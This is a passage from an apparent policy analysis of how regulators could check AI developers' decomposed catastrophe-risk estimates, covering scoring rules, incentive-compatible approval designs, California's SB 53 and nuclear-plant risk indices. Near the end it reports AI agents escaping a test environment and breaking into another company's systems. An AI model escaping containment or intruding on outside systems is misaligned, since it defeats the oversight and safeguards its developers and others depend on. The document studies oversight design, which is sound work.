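The probability of catastrophe, q₁, can coherently take any value x from 0 to p, with q₂ = p − x and q₃ = 1 − p. The probability of catastrophe given the precursor, x/p, can therefore be anything from 0 to 1.

In the running example, an attempt has a 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005 chance of getting past both safeguards. Coherence allows the chance that it ends in catastrophe to be anything from 0 to 0.005. With 200 attempts a year, the headline estimate can be anything from 0 to 1 a year. That range includes the regulator's limit of 0.0001, which the developer can reach by lowering its estimate for the last link from 0.002 to 0.0001.

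| What happens to an attempt | Last link at 0.002 | Last link at 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| The first safeguard stops it | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| The second safeguard stops it | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| It gets past both without a catastrophe | 0.00499 | 0.0049995 |
| It ends in catastrophe | 0.00001 | 0.0000005 |
| Total | 1 | 1 |
| Catastrophes a year, from 200 attempts | 0.002 | 0.0001 |

Both columns add up to one, so both submissions are coherent, and they agree on how often each safeguard fails. The developer might justify the lower figure by claiming that an emergency plan would stop 95% of attacks still in preparation, which gives 0.002 × 0.05 = 0.0001. Such a plan is a third safeguard, and nobody would see it work or fail until a dangerous answer had got past the other two and someone had begun to act on it.

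Scoring more precursors lowers the top of the interval but doesn't raise the bottom. Suppose the developer also forecasts how often someone with a dangerous answer starts to build a weapon, and puts this at 0.1 a year. If a catastrophe requires that step too, the headline estimate can be at most 0.1, but it can still be zero. This is because for each outcome with a catastrophe, there is usually a possible outcome that matches it in every scored respect but has no catastrophe. The developer can shift probability from the first outcome to the second without changing any scored forecast.

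The interval's lower limit is above zero only when some of the stated events guarantee the further one. *Direct Algorithms for Checking Coherence and Making Inferences from Conditional Probability*, by Walley, Pelessoni and Vicig, describes a football tournament in which three teams play each other once. A forecaster gives a probability for each of the 27 possible combinations of results. The combinations in which team X wins outright have probabilities that add up to 0.325, so the forecaster can't give X a lower chance than that of winning the tournament. In other combinations X might win on a tiebreak, which raises the upper limit to 0.53. No event short of a catastrophe guarantees one as two victories guarantee the tournament, so a developer faces no such lower limit on its probability of catastrophe.

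Changing the scoring rule doesn't help, because a theorem in *Subjective probability, trivalent logics and compound conditionals* (2023) shows that all bounded, continuous, strictly proper rules allow the same coherent conditional forecasts. *Constriction for sets of probabilities* (2023) points out that de Finetti also didn't say how to choose a value within the interval. To reject 0.0001 in favour of 0.002, a regulator needs evidence about the last link itself.

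Conditions that might have zero probability weaken the check further. Suppose a developer forecasts what will happen if all its safeguards fail at once. It gives a probability of 0.9 to its staff shutting the model down within an hour, and 0.7 to the model running for longer than that. Only one of these can happen, so their probabilities shouldn't add up to more than 1. Schervish and colleagues show that forecasts like these still count as coherent in de Finetti's sense if the condition could have probability zero, since all bets on them would then be called off. If the developer has to give the condition a positive probability, such as 0.01, the contradiction becomes visible. The probabilities of the safeguards failing and each outcome following would be 0.009 and 0.007, which add up to more than the 0.01 probability of the safeguards failing at all. A regulator should therefore require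 a positive probability for every condition in the model. Walley and colleagues also warn that the standard linear programs can give wrong answers when a condition may have zero probability.

### One safeguard on two paths

A developer loses some of this freedom when the same safeguard appears on both a rare path and a frequent one. Suppose the second safeguard, the filter that checks answers, also handles malware requests. In a year, only ten weapon requests reach it but 1,000 malware requests do, and outside reviewers count how many dangerous answers get through.

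The developer believes the filter fails 10% of the time but would like to report 0.005, because 200 × 0.05 × 0.005 × 0.002 = 0.0001, exactly the regulator's limit. If reviewers could check the figure only against the ten weapon requests, they might well miss the misreport, since a filter that fails 10% of the time stops all ten in 35% of years. But if the model has a single failure probability for the filter, reviewers can also check it against the 1,000 malware requests, where they would find about 100 failures instead of the five that the developer's figure implies. The expected loss from misreporting under the log rule grows from 2.1 nats for the ten weapon requests to 211 nats for all 1,010.

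A submission that reports 0.10 for malware and 0.005 for weapons is still coherent, because the laws of probability don't require the two figures to match. Even an accurate overall failure rate would barely limit the figure for weapons. If the filter failed on 101 of 1,010 requests, 1,000 for malware and 10 for weapons, it might have stopped every weapon request and failed on 10.1% of the malware requests, or failed on every weapon request and on 9.1% of the malware requests.

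The judgement that the cases are alike links the two figures. De Finetti called events exchangeable if the probability of a pattern of results depends only on how many failures it contains, not on which cases failed. He proved that long sequences of such events behave like independent trials with a common but unknown failure rate. *De Finetti for mathematics undergraduates* (2021) gives a self-contained proof. A developer has to learn about weapon requests from malware requests if it accepts exchangeability, but it can keep the two figures separate if it rejects that judgement.

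The obvious way to defend a lower figure for weapons is therefore to argue that the filter is better at recognising weapon requests. This may be true, because the developer may have trained the filter on many more examples of them, or set it to block them on weaker evidence and accepted more false alarms. AISI's tests found large differences of this kind. But the filter could also fail more often on weapon requests, because people who want a weapon may be more patient and skilled than people who want malware. In that case the shared figure of 0.10 would understate the risk, and the developer should report a higher one.

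An outside body could test the argument by planting 400 requests of each type. If the developer's two figures are right, about 40 malware requests and only two weapon requests should get past the filter. If about 40 of each get through, the developer has no basis for separate figures. Weapon requests are harder to disguise realistically than malware requests, because there are fewer real cases to copy.

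### Two routes to one number

A developer can also contradict itself by estimating the same quantity in two ways and getting different answers. Nau gives an example from Lindley, Tversky and Brown in which a person assigns probabilities to four events, exactly one of which will happen. The person gives one event, H, a probability of 0.33. But they also give another event, N, a probability of 0.12, and say that H has a probability of 0.41 if N doesn't happen. Together, these two figures imply that H has a probability of 0.88 × 0.41 = 0.36. Nau uses a linear program to find coherent numbers close to the original ones, which changes H to 0.343 and adjusts most of the other figures.

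In the running example, we can calculate the number of dangerous answers that reach customers in two ways. The first is to multiply through the chain, which gives 200 × 0.05 × 0.005 = 0.05 a year with the false figure of 0.005 for the filter. The second is to work backward from what outside reviewers find. Suppose the developer also has to forecast how many dangerous answers the reviewers will find in a year, and honestly says 0.4. If the reviewers find 40% of these answers, the true number is 0.4 ÷ 0.4 = 1 a year, 20 times the figure from the chain.

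The developer can't remove the contradiction by changing its estimate of the reviewers' skill. Even if the reviewers found every dangerous answer that got through the filter, there would have to be at least 0.4 such answers a year. With ten attempts a year reaching the filter, the filter's failure probability would have to be at least 0.04. Coherence does set a lower limit above zero here, because the reviewers can only find answers that got through.

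The developer could keep 0.005 for the filter only by cutting its forecast of the reviewers' finds from 0.4 a year to 0.05 or less. That forecast is scored, but not very severely. The honest figure of 0.4 implies a 33% chance of at least one find in a year, and 0.05 implies about 5%, so several years might pass before the difference hurt the developer's score.

The developer might instead argue that most of the answers the reviewers find came from somewhere else, such as a stolen copy of the model without safeguards. That would be right if its logs were complete and contained no conversation matching those answers. But this wouldn't necessarily lower the headline estimate. If 0.95 dangerous answers a year come from a stolen copy and the last link is the same, they add 0.95 × 0.002 = 0.0019, and the total returns to 0.002. The developer would have a good reason to leave answers out only if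 they came from another company's model.

Estimating a risk in two ways adds little if neither estimate uses a scored number. Comparing a direct estimate of the risk with the product of the probabilities in the chain could expose an honest mistake, but a developer that wanted to mislead the regulator would set both to 0.0001. More generally, when two numbers disagree, the developer decides which to change, and it has a strong incentive to keep the one that reviewers can check and adjust the other.

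### Nested levels of harm

Forecasts for different levels of harm also have to be consistent. Suppose the developer expects 20 cyberattacks a year that rely on its system and cause at least $1 million of damage, two that cause at least $10 million, and 0.002 that cause at least $10 billion. The expected number can't rise with the damage threshold, because every attack that meets a higher threshold also meets the lower ones. A forecast of 0.001 attacks a year that cause at least $1 billion would therefore contradict the forecast of 0.002 that cause at least $10 billion.

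This rule mostly prevents a developer from overstating the rare event. If a developer predicts two attacks a year above $10 million, it can predict at most two a year above $10 billion, but it can still predict 0.002, 0.0001 or zero.

The smaller attacks are more useful when the developer's claim covers several levels. Suppose the developer says that a new monitor for suspicious accounts stops 95% of attacks at every level. Its forecast then falls from 0.002 to 0.0001 a year for attacks above $10 billion, and from 20 to one a year for attacks above $1 million. If 20 of the smaller attacks happen anyway, the regulator can reject the claim within a year.

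To avoid this test, the developer could say that the monitor stops mainly the largest attacks. This is a reasonable claim if large attacks take longer to prepare. Suppose the monitor catches a tenth of the remaining attackers each day. It then misses 90% of attacks that take one day, but only 0.9²⁸ ≈ 5% of those that take four weeks. The developer could then claim that the monitor reduces the largest attacks 20-fold but hardly changes the number of small ones.

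The calculation assumes that an attacker who escapes notice on Monday is no more likely than anyone else to escape it on Tuesday. If some attackers know how to avoid the monitor altogether, they will escape it for all four weeks, and they are probably the ones capable of a $10 billion attack. The developer could support its argument with records, including records of attacks by outside testers, showing that the monitor catches long-running attacks much more often than short ones.

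A developer may also link the levels by assuming how quickly attacks become rarer as damage grows. In the figures above, attacks become ten times rarer for each tenfold increase in damage. A developer that adopts this pattern can calculate the 0.002 from the two frequent levels, and would have to abandon the pattern to report 0.0001. It might argue that no single target could suffer $10 billion of damage. That argument would hold for attacks on individual businesses, but not if one flaw in widely used software let an attacker reach thousands of them at once.

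### Forecasts before and after the condition is met

Coherence in de Finetti's sense applies to probabilities that a forecaster holds at the same time. A regulator can add a rule that links forecasts made at different times. Under this rule, if a developer learns that the condition in one of its conditional forecasts has been met, and learns nothing else relevant, its new forecast must equal its earlier conditional forecast.

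Suppose that in November the developer forecasts the first safeguard's failure probability for the following year. The developer puts the probability that someone will publish a universal jailbreak before New Year at 0.5. It reports a failure probability of 0.06 if that happens and 0.05 if it doesn't. Its overall forecast must then be 0.5 × 0.06 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.055, which gives a headline estimate of 0.0022 a year.

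Someone publishes a jailbreak in December. In January the developer has to forecast the failure probability that 200 attempts will test, and it knows the jailbreak will raise that probability to 0.22. If it keeps its forecast at 0.06, reviewers will probably find about 44 failures where it forecast 12. If it changes the forecast to 0.22, it contradicts what it said in November. If it had believed 0.22 in November, its overall forecast should have been 0.135 and its headline estimate 0.0054.

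A trader who knew the developer would change its figure this way could profit. In November, the trader buys a one-dollar bet on a failure for 6 cents, with a refund if no jailbreak appears. If one does appear, the trader sells the same bet in January for 22 cents and gains 16 cents. To guarantee a profit in either case, the trader can add a small side bet against the jailbreak, for example by paying 5 cents for a bet that returns 10 cents if no jailbreak appears. The total gain is then 11 cents with a jailbreak and 5 cents without one.

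The developer can defend the new figure by saying that it has learned more than the condition specified. For example, in November it may have expected a jailbreak that only a skilled person could use, but the one in December needed no skill. That is a good reason to revise the forecast if the condition was vague. But if the November forecast already covered "any universal jailbreak", the developer should have averaged over severe jailbreaks as well as mild ones, so the defence is weak.

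A long record of revisions can show which explanation is right, though a single revision rarely does. Before the extra information arrives, a coherent forecaster must expect its later forecasts to equal its present one on average. If it expected otherwise, it should change the present forecast immediately. Suppose the conditions of 20 forecasts are met, and the developer then raises 18 of them by an average of 0.04 and lowers two by an average of 0.05. The mean change is an increase of 0.031. A few large decreases could have balanced many small increases, but these two are too small. Unless one unexpected event caused most of the changes, the original figures were probably too low.

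This rule is weakest for the last link. Suppose the developer reports in January that a dangerous answer has a 0.0001 chance of leading to catastrophe. In May, such an answer gets past both safeguards. The developer can satisfy the rule by repeating its figure, and the outcome will almost certainly not count against it. The regulator would find a contradiction only if the developer had given a different figure elsewhere, for instance to its insurer.

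## Where a developer would shade its numbers, and what that costs

Coherence barely constrains the last link, so only the score could discourage a developer from shading it. But the same submission earns the developer a score for accuracy and, if the headline estimate is low enough, approval to sell its model. A developer that wants both will weigh the value of approval against how much a false number would lower its score.

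### The same cut in four places

In the running example, the developer believes the headline estimate is 0.002 a year and needs it to be 0.0001. It can get there by dividing any one of its four figures by 20. Under the log rule, the expected loss from misreporting a link is the number of cases times the loss per case:

First safeguard: 200 × [0.05 ln 20 + 0.95 ln(0.95/0.9975)] = 200 × (0.1498 − 0.0464) = 20.7

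Second safeguard: 10 × [0.10 ln 20 + 0.90 ln(0.90/0.995)] = 10 × (0.2996 − 0.0903) = 2.1

Last link: 1 × [0.002 ln 20 + 0.998 ln(0.998/0.9999)] = 0.0060 − 0.0019 = 0.0041

For the attempt count, the Poisson penalty gives 10 − 200 + 200 ln 20 = 409.

| Where the developer makes the cut | Belief | Report | Cases a year | Expected loss a year (nats) | Price per nat that deters the cut, if approval is worth 1 |
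|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse attempts | 200 | 10 | (a direct count) | 409 | 0.0024 |
| First safeguard fails | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 200 | 20.7 | 0.048 |
| Second safeguard fails | 0.10 | 0.005 | 10 | 2.1 | 0.48 |
| Catastrophe follows | 0.002 | 0.0001 | 1 | 0.0041 | 244 |

Making the same cut in the last link carries a scoring penalty about 100,000 times smaller than making it in the attempt count. Spreading the cut over several figures hardly reduces the penalty further. The smallest penalty comes from reporting 199.998 attempts, 0.04999 for the first safeguard, 0.0998 for the second and 0.0001002 for the last link. The first three figures round to the developer's honest estimates of 200, 0.05 and 0.1.

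Under scoring, a strategic developer would distort its estimate for the link with the fewest cases. It would report precursor rates honestly, as an honest developer would, so a good record on those rates doesn't help the regulator tell the two apart.

The last column of the table shows how heavily the regulator would have to weight the score. If approval is worth $1 billion, each nat must cost $244 billion to deter the cut in the last link. At that price, a catastrophe would cost an honest developer about $1.5 trillion and a dishonest one about $2.2 trillion. In a year when a dangerous answer gets out but no catastrophe follows, the dishonest developer would pay about $0.46 billion less than the honest one. A company that would go bankrupt after a catastrophe either way can ignore the trillion-dollar penalties, so the score would reward it for lying.

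Switching to another proper scoring rule wouldn't solve this. Under any proper rule, the lower figure scores at least as well as the higher one when no catastrophe happens. The lie can hurt the developer's score only in the one case in 500 that ends in catastrophe, so to deter the lie, the extra penalty in that case must be at least 500 times the value of approval.

Smaller lies reduce a developer's expected score even less. A developer that believes its risk is 0.0002 only has to halve its figure, which lowers its expected score by 0.00004 nats, and deterring it would take about 26,000 units per nat. Wrongly approving this developer would do less harm than wrongly approving one at 0.002, but it would still have twice the permitted risk.

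All these prices assume that the developer cares only about its average payment. A cautious company, like those Liu and Saona study, would weigh the trillion-dollar penalty more heavily than its average cost, so a lower price might deter it, as long as it expected to survive and pay.

### Charging for the stake in the decision

In 2011, the computer scientist Craig Boutilier worked out how to pay a forecaster who has a stake in the decision. In his example, from *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, a mayor asks the local weather forecaster for the probability of rain. If it is above a certain threshold, she will rent a banquet hall for a ceremony instead of holding it in the park. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and gains if the mayor rents it. When the forecaster's honest estimate is just below the threshold, the forecaster has a reason to exaggerate it, even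 if the mayor pays by a proper scoring rule.

Boutilier's remedy is to subtract the forecaster's gain from her pay:

payment = proper score − the forecaster's gain from the decision

She still receives the gain from her relative, so the two cancel and only the score influences her report. Boutilier proves that this works for any proper score, and that every payment rule that makes honesty optimal has this form.

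The remedy effectively charges the developer a fee for approval equal to everything it would gain from approval. If approval is worth $1 billion, the developer pays $1 billion when the regulator approves its model. The developer then does best by reporting honestly, but only by a small margin. At $10,000 per nat, the twenty-fold cut in the last link costs it an expected $41, so if the fee is more than $41 too low, the developer does better by lying.

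No regulator could estimate the value of a frontier model that precisely. Boutilier shows that if the regulator knows the value of each decision to within a range of $100 million, the developer can gain at most $200 million by misreporting. The limit falls to $100 million if the regulator always uses the same point in each range, such as the bottom. He also suggests making the score most sensitive near the threshold, because a misreport elsewhere doesn't change the decision. That would raise the $41, but the penalty after a catastrophe would still have to be at least 500 times any gain the fee didn't cover.

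A fee that takes the whole value of approval also leaves a developer with little reason to apply. The regulator could create the same incentives by charging nothing for approval and paying $1 billion to every developer it refuses. According to Boutilier, this is the smallest compensation that guarantees an expert won't regret taking part, but here it would reward companies for building models too dangerous to sell. The regulator could avoid paying by making the forecast a condition of selling the model.

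Boutilier finds that an expert who doesn't know the decision rule generally has less to gain from misreporting, though still something. Keeping the limit secret might therefore help, but in the last link of the chain it could make misreporting worse. A developer that reports one in a million instead of 0.002 worsens its expected score by only 0.013 nats, so if it didn't know the limit, it could choose a much lower figure to be safe.

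### A bar stricter than the limit

If the regulator can't charge for approval, it can still choose which reports to approve. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026) study this case in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*. In their model, an agent privately knows the probability that an action will succeed, and may report a different one. A proper score rewards the agent for accuracy, and the agent gains more if an overseer lets it act. The overseer wants to approve every agent whose true probability is above some threshold and refuse the rest.

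If a slightly higher report raises a developer's chance of approval, the approval rule can't also keep reports honest. The gain from exaggerating is roughly proportional to the exaggeration, while the expected Brier loss grows only with its square, so a small enough exaggeration always benefits the developer.

Exaggeration would be harmless if the chance of approval rose in a straight line with the reported probability. Under the Brier rule, all agents would then exaggerate by the same amount (except near the ends of the scale), and the overseer could subtract it. But a straight-line rule can't separate good agents from bad ones, because agents just above and just below the threshold would have almost the same chance of approval. To separate them, the chance of approval has to curve or jump, and then agents with different beliefs send the same report. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that the best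 approval rule is never a straight line, as long as approval isn't worth too much compared with the score.

The overseer can still make the right decisions by allowing for the exaggeration. In the paper's example, the threshold is 0.4 and approval is worth 0.09 Brier points to the agent. The overseer approves only reports of 0.7 or more, because an agent exactly at the threshold would lose (0.7 − 0.4)² = 0.09 points by reporting 0.7, which cancels the gain from approval. Lovén and Tarkoma call this 0.7 cutoff the reserve.

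| Agent's true probability | Cost of claiming 0.7 | What it reports | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.16 | 0.3 | Refused |
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.7 | Approved |
| 0.8 | (no need to claim it) | 0.8 | Approved |

The agent at 0.5 lies, but the overseer wanted to approve it anyway. With the bar at 0.4, every agent above 0.1 could have claimed 0.4 and been approved. The overseer doesn't need to know how many good and bad agents there are. The method works for every strictly proper score, although the bar depends on which score is used.

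The approval rate can also rise over a range of reports instead of jumping from 0% to 100% at a single point. In the same example, the result would be the same if the overseer approved 11% of the agents that report 0.5, 44% of those that report 0.6 and all of those that report 0.7. But if the rate rises slightly too gradually, some agents just above the threshold report less than 0.7 and risk refusal.

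Even when the bar sorts agents correctly, it spoils the reports for other uses. Every agent between 0.4 and 0.7 reports 0.7, so an insurer setting premiums from the reports, or a regulator adding up the risks of several developers, would be working with false figures.

A developer gains approval by reporting a low risk, so its bar has to lie below the limit, and it can't go lower than zero. Under the Brier rule, a developer whose true risk is exactly 0.0001 loses only 0.0001² = 0.00000001 by claiming zero. A reserve exists only if approval is worth no more than that penalty. If approval is worth $1 billion, a full Brier point would have to cost the developer $100 quadrillion, so in practice there is no usable reserve.

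Lovén and Tarkoma also write that when no reserve exists, the overseer can approve the most extreme reports at random, with a probability low enough that an agent at the threshold gains nothing by lying. If a full Brier point were worth as much as approval, the regulator could approve only one in 100 million developers that claimed zero risk.

Under the log rule, a reserve always exists in theory, because the penalty for wrongly claiming zero is unlimited. But the reserve can be absurdly low. Suppose the regulator charges 244 units per nat, the rate that deters the developer in the running example, and approves any report of 0.0001 or less. Developers with a true risk between 0.0001 and 0.002 would still claim 0.0001 and be approved. To keep them all out at that rate, the regulator would have to set the bar at about 6 × 10⁻²³ a year. If it limited penalties by accepting no report below one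 in a million, it would need to charge at least 2,770 units per nat for any bar to work.

Both designs also rely on facts that a regulator of catastrophic risk wouldn't have. Boutilier assumes that the outcome becomes known whatever the decision, just as the mayor finds out whether it rains no matter where she holds her ceremony. A regulator would never see the outcome of releasing a model it refused, and would see too few outcomes from an approved model to check the last link.

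The regulator would also have to know how much the developer values approval compared with a good score. Lovén and Tarkoma list this among the assumptions that may not hold for deployed AI systems. The value of approval could change within weeks if a competitor released a better model, and the developer would know more about that value than the regulator would.

Lovén and Tarkoma's main results concern one probability and a one-time decision. A chain has four figures, and the developer could meet any threshold for the headline estimate by changing the figure it would be penalized least for changing. With several figures, the reserve becomes a set of combinations instead of a single number, which would be much harder to turn into a rule.

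In theory, false reports cluster at the limit, whereas honest ones should be more spread out, so a cluster is a useful warning sign. If eight out of ten submissions had headline estimates just below 0.0001, the regulator would have reason to look closely at the last links in their risk models. But there are few frontier developers, and a cluster can also arise innocently, because engineers may stop adding safeguards once their honest estimate meets the limit.

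### Deterrents outside the score

The argument against pessimism is that a developer has other reasons to be honest, and most of them don't depend on a catastrophe. If a lie has a one in ten chance of coming to light, a penalty of ten times the value of approval is enough to cancel the gain, whereas a penalty based on the score would have to be at least 500 times that value.

Reputation is the deterrent with the least direct evidence. Lovén and Tarkoma suggest that an overseer could partly restore honesty over repeated dealings by threatening to withdraw approval when it detects false reports, but they don't work this out. They show that the number of observations needed to detect an exaggeration grows with the inverse square of its size, so an exaggeration half as large takes four times as many observations to detect. With only one case a year at the last link, an overseer would rarely catch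 anyone there.

A concern for reputation can discourage honesty. *A Consensual Linear Opinion Pool* (2012) remarks that experts with a reputation to protect might forecast close to the likely consensus. If every other developer reported 0.0001, a company that honestly reported 0.002 would look like the most dangerous. The industry as a whole has a reason to want accurate reports, because an "AI Three Mile Island" could devastate the entire sector, as *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues. But developers face a collective action problem, because each keeps the full profit from its own low estimate and shares the damage to the industry's name with the others. These arguments are reasonable, but they aren't data on how AI developers report risk.

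Employees are a more promising check, since someone in the company has to write the 0.0001, and colleagues may remember that it was 0.002 a month earlier. In June 2024, current and former OpenAI employees published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". An analysis by the California State Assembly quotes the letter's complaint that AI companies have financial incentives to avoid effective oversight and only "weak obligations" to share what they know about risks. The letter shows that some employees will criticise the industry in public, but it didn't expose a false risk estimate.

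California's SB 53 has since given such employees some protection. According to the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025), the law bans retaliation and gag clauses and requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel. Developers must send monthly updates to the person who made the report and brief officers or directors quarterly.

The whistleblower protection covers only staff whose job is to assess, manage or address critical safety incidents, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025). The California Legislature removed contractors while amending the bill, which could exclude many of the outside testers who measure safeguards. A whistleblower who sues can win only a court order and legal fees, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025).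 It is too early to say whether the system works, because the state's yearly reports on it start in 2027, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

A whistleblower also needs evidence. For the first two safeguards, an employee can show that the test results don't match the submission. For the last link, the only proof may be an earlier draft or an email with a higher figure. Managers who wanted a low estimate could make sure nobody wrote the higher one down, unless the regulator required the developer to keep every draft and a record of who changed it.

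Legal liability has a similar weakness. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). The catastrophe in the running example would qualify, since the law's definition includes events that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people (California Legislature, *California SB 53*, 2025). But a late change exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith (California State Assembly analysis).

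A developer that reported ten attempts when its logs showed 200 would find it hard to use this exemption. But one that reported 0.0001 for the last link could call the figure a professional judgement about something that has never happened, and could probably find an expert who agreed. Unless internal documents contradict the figure, liability, like the score, deters a developer least from shading its number for the last link.

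The fine is also small. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* caps it at $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. If approval is worth $1 billion, a single fine would take at most 0.1% of the gain, even if the developer were certain to be caught.

Liability might also make developers say less. A reader of the online explainer *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* objected that a developer's safest response to the ban on false statements is to say nothing about catastrophic risk. Requiring developers to submit numbers would remove that option, but they could still avoid making internal estimates that might later contradict their submissions.

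Developers can owe much larger sums under other laws, and California is now using those laws. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI for information about this and other incidents, and asked anyone who knew more to come forward (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026).

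On 16 November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that it "misled and endangered the public" by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). The complaint calls the company's safety promises deceptive and asks the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged conduct (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). Unlike a fixed fine, that payment would grow with what the company gained. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it had published detailed reports on the incident and strengthened its safeguards.

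No court has yet tested the allegations, but the lawsuit shows that a developer can be sued within four months of a visible safeguard failure. It is much weaker evidence that a state would sue over a low estimate for a link that nobody had seen tested, because this case followed an actual break-in and concerns assurances made in words rather than numbers.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI misled anyone or made a mistake. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* reports that, according to the Attorney General's office, the company "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. Ignoring the signs would support the charge of deception, but OpenAI may have missed them by mistake. Anthropic made a similar mistake when it overlooked transcripts.

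A regulator should find a mistaken developer easier to deal with than a strategic one. When reviewers find more failures of the first safeguard than an honest developer forecast, the developer will want to correct its figure, and doing so will improve its score. But neither the failure count nor the score will correct a mistake in the last link.

Mistakes in the last link can also let dangerous models through, because the developers who underestimate their risk are the ones who pass the limit. Suppose ten honest developers each have a true risk of 0.0005 a year, five times the limit. Five overestimate it tenfold and report 0.005, and five underestimate it tenfold and report 0.00005. The regulator approves the five that underestimated. Nobody has lied, and the average error on a logarithmic scale is zero, but every approved model is five times as dangerous as the limit allows. The closest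 evidence on how often firms' errors favour the firm comes from banks, which have reported their own risk estimates to supervisors for decades.

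## How nuclear and bank regulators check firms' own risk models

Nuclear plants and large banks estimate their risks with their own models, and their regulators compare parts of those estimates with what happens. Neither regime scores a whole chain as the proposal would. In both, the firm also supplies numbers that the regulator can't check, and economists have measured how much banks skew even the numbers it can check in their own favor.

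### An index for reactor safety equipment

Every American nuclear plant has a decomposed risk model called a probabilistic risk assessment. It starts with events such as a loss of power from the grid, follows the equipment and staff that should respond, and ends with damage to the reactor core. Its main estimate is the core damage frequency, the expected number of such accidents per year. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can check how often a single plant's pumps and generators work, but not its core damage frequency. The NRC's Mitigating Systems Performance Index combines the equipment data with the estimated frequency.

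A training module, NRC's *Mitigating System Performance Index (MSPI)*, sets out the calculation. For each safety system, such as the emergency generators or the pumps that force water into the reactor, the plant does the following every quarter:

1. It counts the hours that each part of the system was out of service over the past three years, the times it was called on, and the times it failed.
2. It turns these counts into an unavailability (the share of time out of service) and an unreliability (the chance of failing when needed).
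3. It subtracts a baseline, mostly drawn from the industry's average performance.
4. It multiplies each difference by the component's importance, which comes from the plant's own risk model.
5. It adds up the results and compares the total with fixed thresholds.

As a formula, with a sum over all the monitored components,

index = Σ B × (observed unavailability − baseline) + Σ B′ × (estimated unreliability − baseline)

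B and B′ are Birnbaum importances. They measure how much the core damage frequency would rise if a component that always worked became one that never did. A plant can calculate them from

B = core damage frequency × FV / p

where p is the probability of the failure in the plant's model and FV, the Fussell–Vesely importance, is the share of the core damage frequency that involves that failure. The index is therefore an estimate of how much the plant's recent equipment record has raised its core damage frequency.

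The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade body, gives sample values for one high-pressure pump in a draft of its rules, NEI's *MSPI Basis Document Development* (2005). For time out of service, p is 0.0032 and FV is 0.00385, a ratio of 1.20. For failures to start, the ratio is 1.13, which the plant triples to 3.39 to allow for causes that could disable several pumps at once. The remaining figures here are invented. Suppose the plant's core damage frequency is 0.00002, or one in 50,000 years, and the pump was out of service for 180 of 24,000 operating hours, or 0.0075 of the time, against a baseline of 0.0035. Its contribution is

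0.00002 × 1.20 × 0.004 = 9.6 × 10⁻⁸

Failures to start are too rare for a simple ratio. One failure in 50 starts would give 2%, and none would give zero. NRC therefore uses

unreliability = (failures + a) / (starts + a + b)

where a and b represent the industry's past experience. With a = 0.5 and b = 249.5, which correspond to an industry average of 0.002, one failure in 50 starts gives 1.5/300 = 0.005. The contribution is 0.00002 × 3.39 × (0.005 − 0.002) = 2.0 × 10⁻⁷, and the index is 3.0 × 10⁻⁷ if everything else in the system performs at its baseline.

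The system is "green" below 10⁻⁶, "white" from 10⁻⁶, "yellow" from 10⁻⁵ and "red" from 10⁻⁴. The NRC pays more attention to a plant as its colours worsen. The last column below shows what happens if the plant's model gives the pump half the importance.

| Failures in 50 starts | Estimated unreliability | Index | Index with half the importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0017 | 0.07 × 10⁻⁶ (green) | 0.04 × 10⁻⁶ (green) |
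| 1 | 0.0050 | 0.30 × 10⁻⁶ (green) | 0.15 × 10⁻⁶ (green) |
| 4 | 0.0150 | 0.98 × 10⁻⁶ (green) | 0.49 × 10⁻⁶ (green) |
| 5 | 0.0183 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ (white) | 0.60 × 10⁻⁶ (green) |
| 9 | 0.0317 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁶ (white) | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ (white) |

The plant reports its failures truthfully in both columns. But with the lower importance, the pump can fail eight times instead of four in three years before the system turns white.

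The index compares the pump with an industry baseline rather than with the failure rate in the plant's own model, so it doesn't test the plant's forecasts. It also doesn't test the importance values, which depend on the rest of the risk model, including the chance that every other safeguard fails too. A plant may operate for its whole life without an accident that would show whether those values are right.

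### Keeping importance values honest

The NRC saw this weakness before it adopted the index. In October 2004 it set up a group of three of its staff and two industry engineers to decide how good a plant's risk model had to be. Parry (2004) writes in *Recommendations of the MSPI PRA Quality Task Group* that the agency was concerned about modelling that "artificially lowers" the importance of a monitored system.

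A plant can lower a system's calculated importance without changing any figure for the system itself. One type of high-pressure pump, for example, becomes less important if the plant assumes in its model that staff could pump in water from the fire-fighting system instead, or that they will reliably lower the reactor's pressure so that low-pressure pumps can take over. An earlier draft of the group's report, NRC's *PRA Quality for MSPI*, found that plants' estimates of the chance that staff fail to lower the pressure varied by almost a factor of 100. In an accident where lowering the pressure is the only backup, the importance of the high-pressure pump varies by the same factor.

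Some of that variation may be real, since plants differ in their layout and in how much time staff have to act. Variation can also arise without any dishonesty. The draft accepts that two similar plants, both with adequate risk models, could need different numbers of failures to change the colour of the same system.

Parry and the group listed the parts of a risk model that most affect the index and asked each plant to check them against an engineering standard, but did not try to prescribe the right values. Plants would also have to resolve significant criticisms from earlier peer reviews or show that they didn't matter. If a plant's importance values looked unusual compared with those of similar plants, NRC would review or audit its model. The group gave reviewers warning signs to look for, such as a plant's estimate of how often an accident-starting event occurs being less than a third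 of the generic figure.

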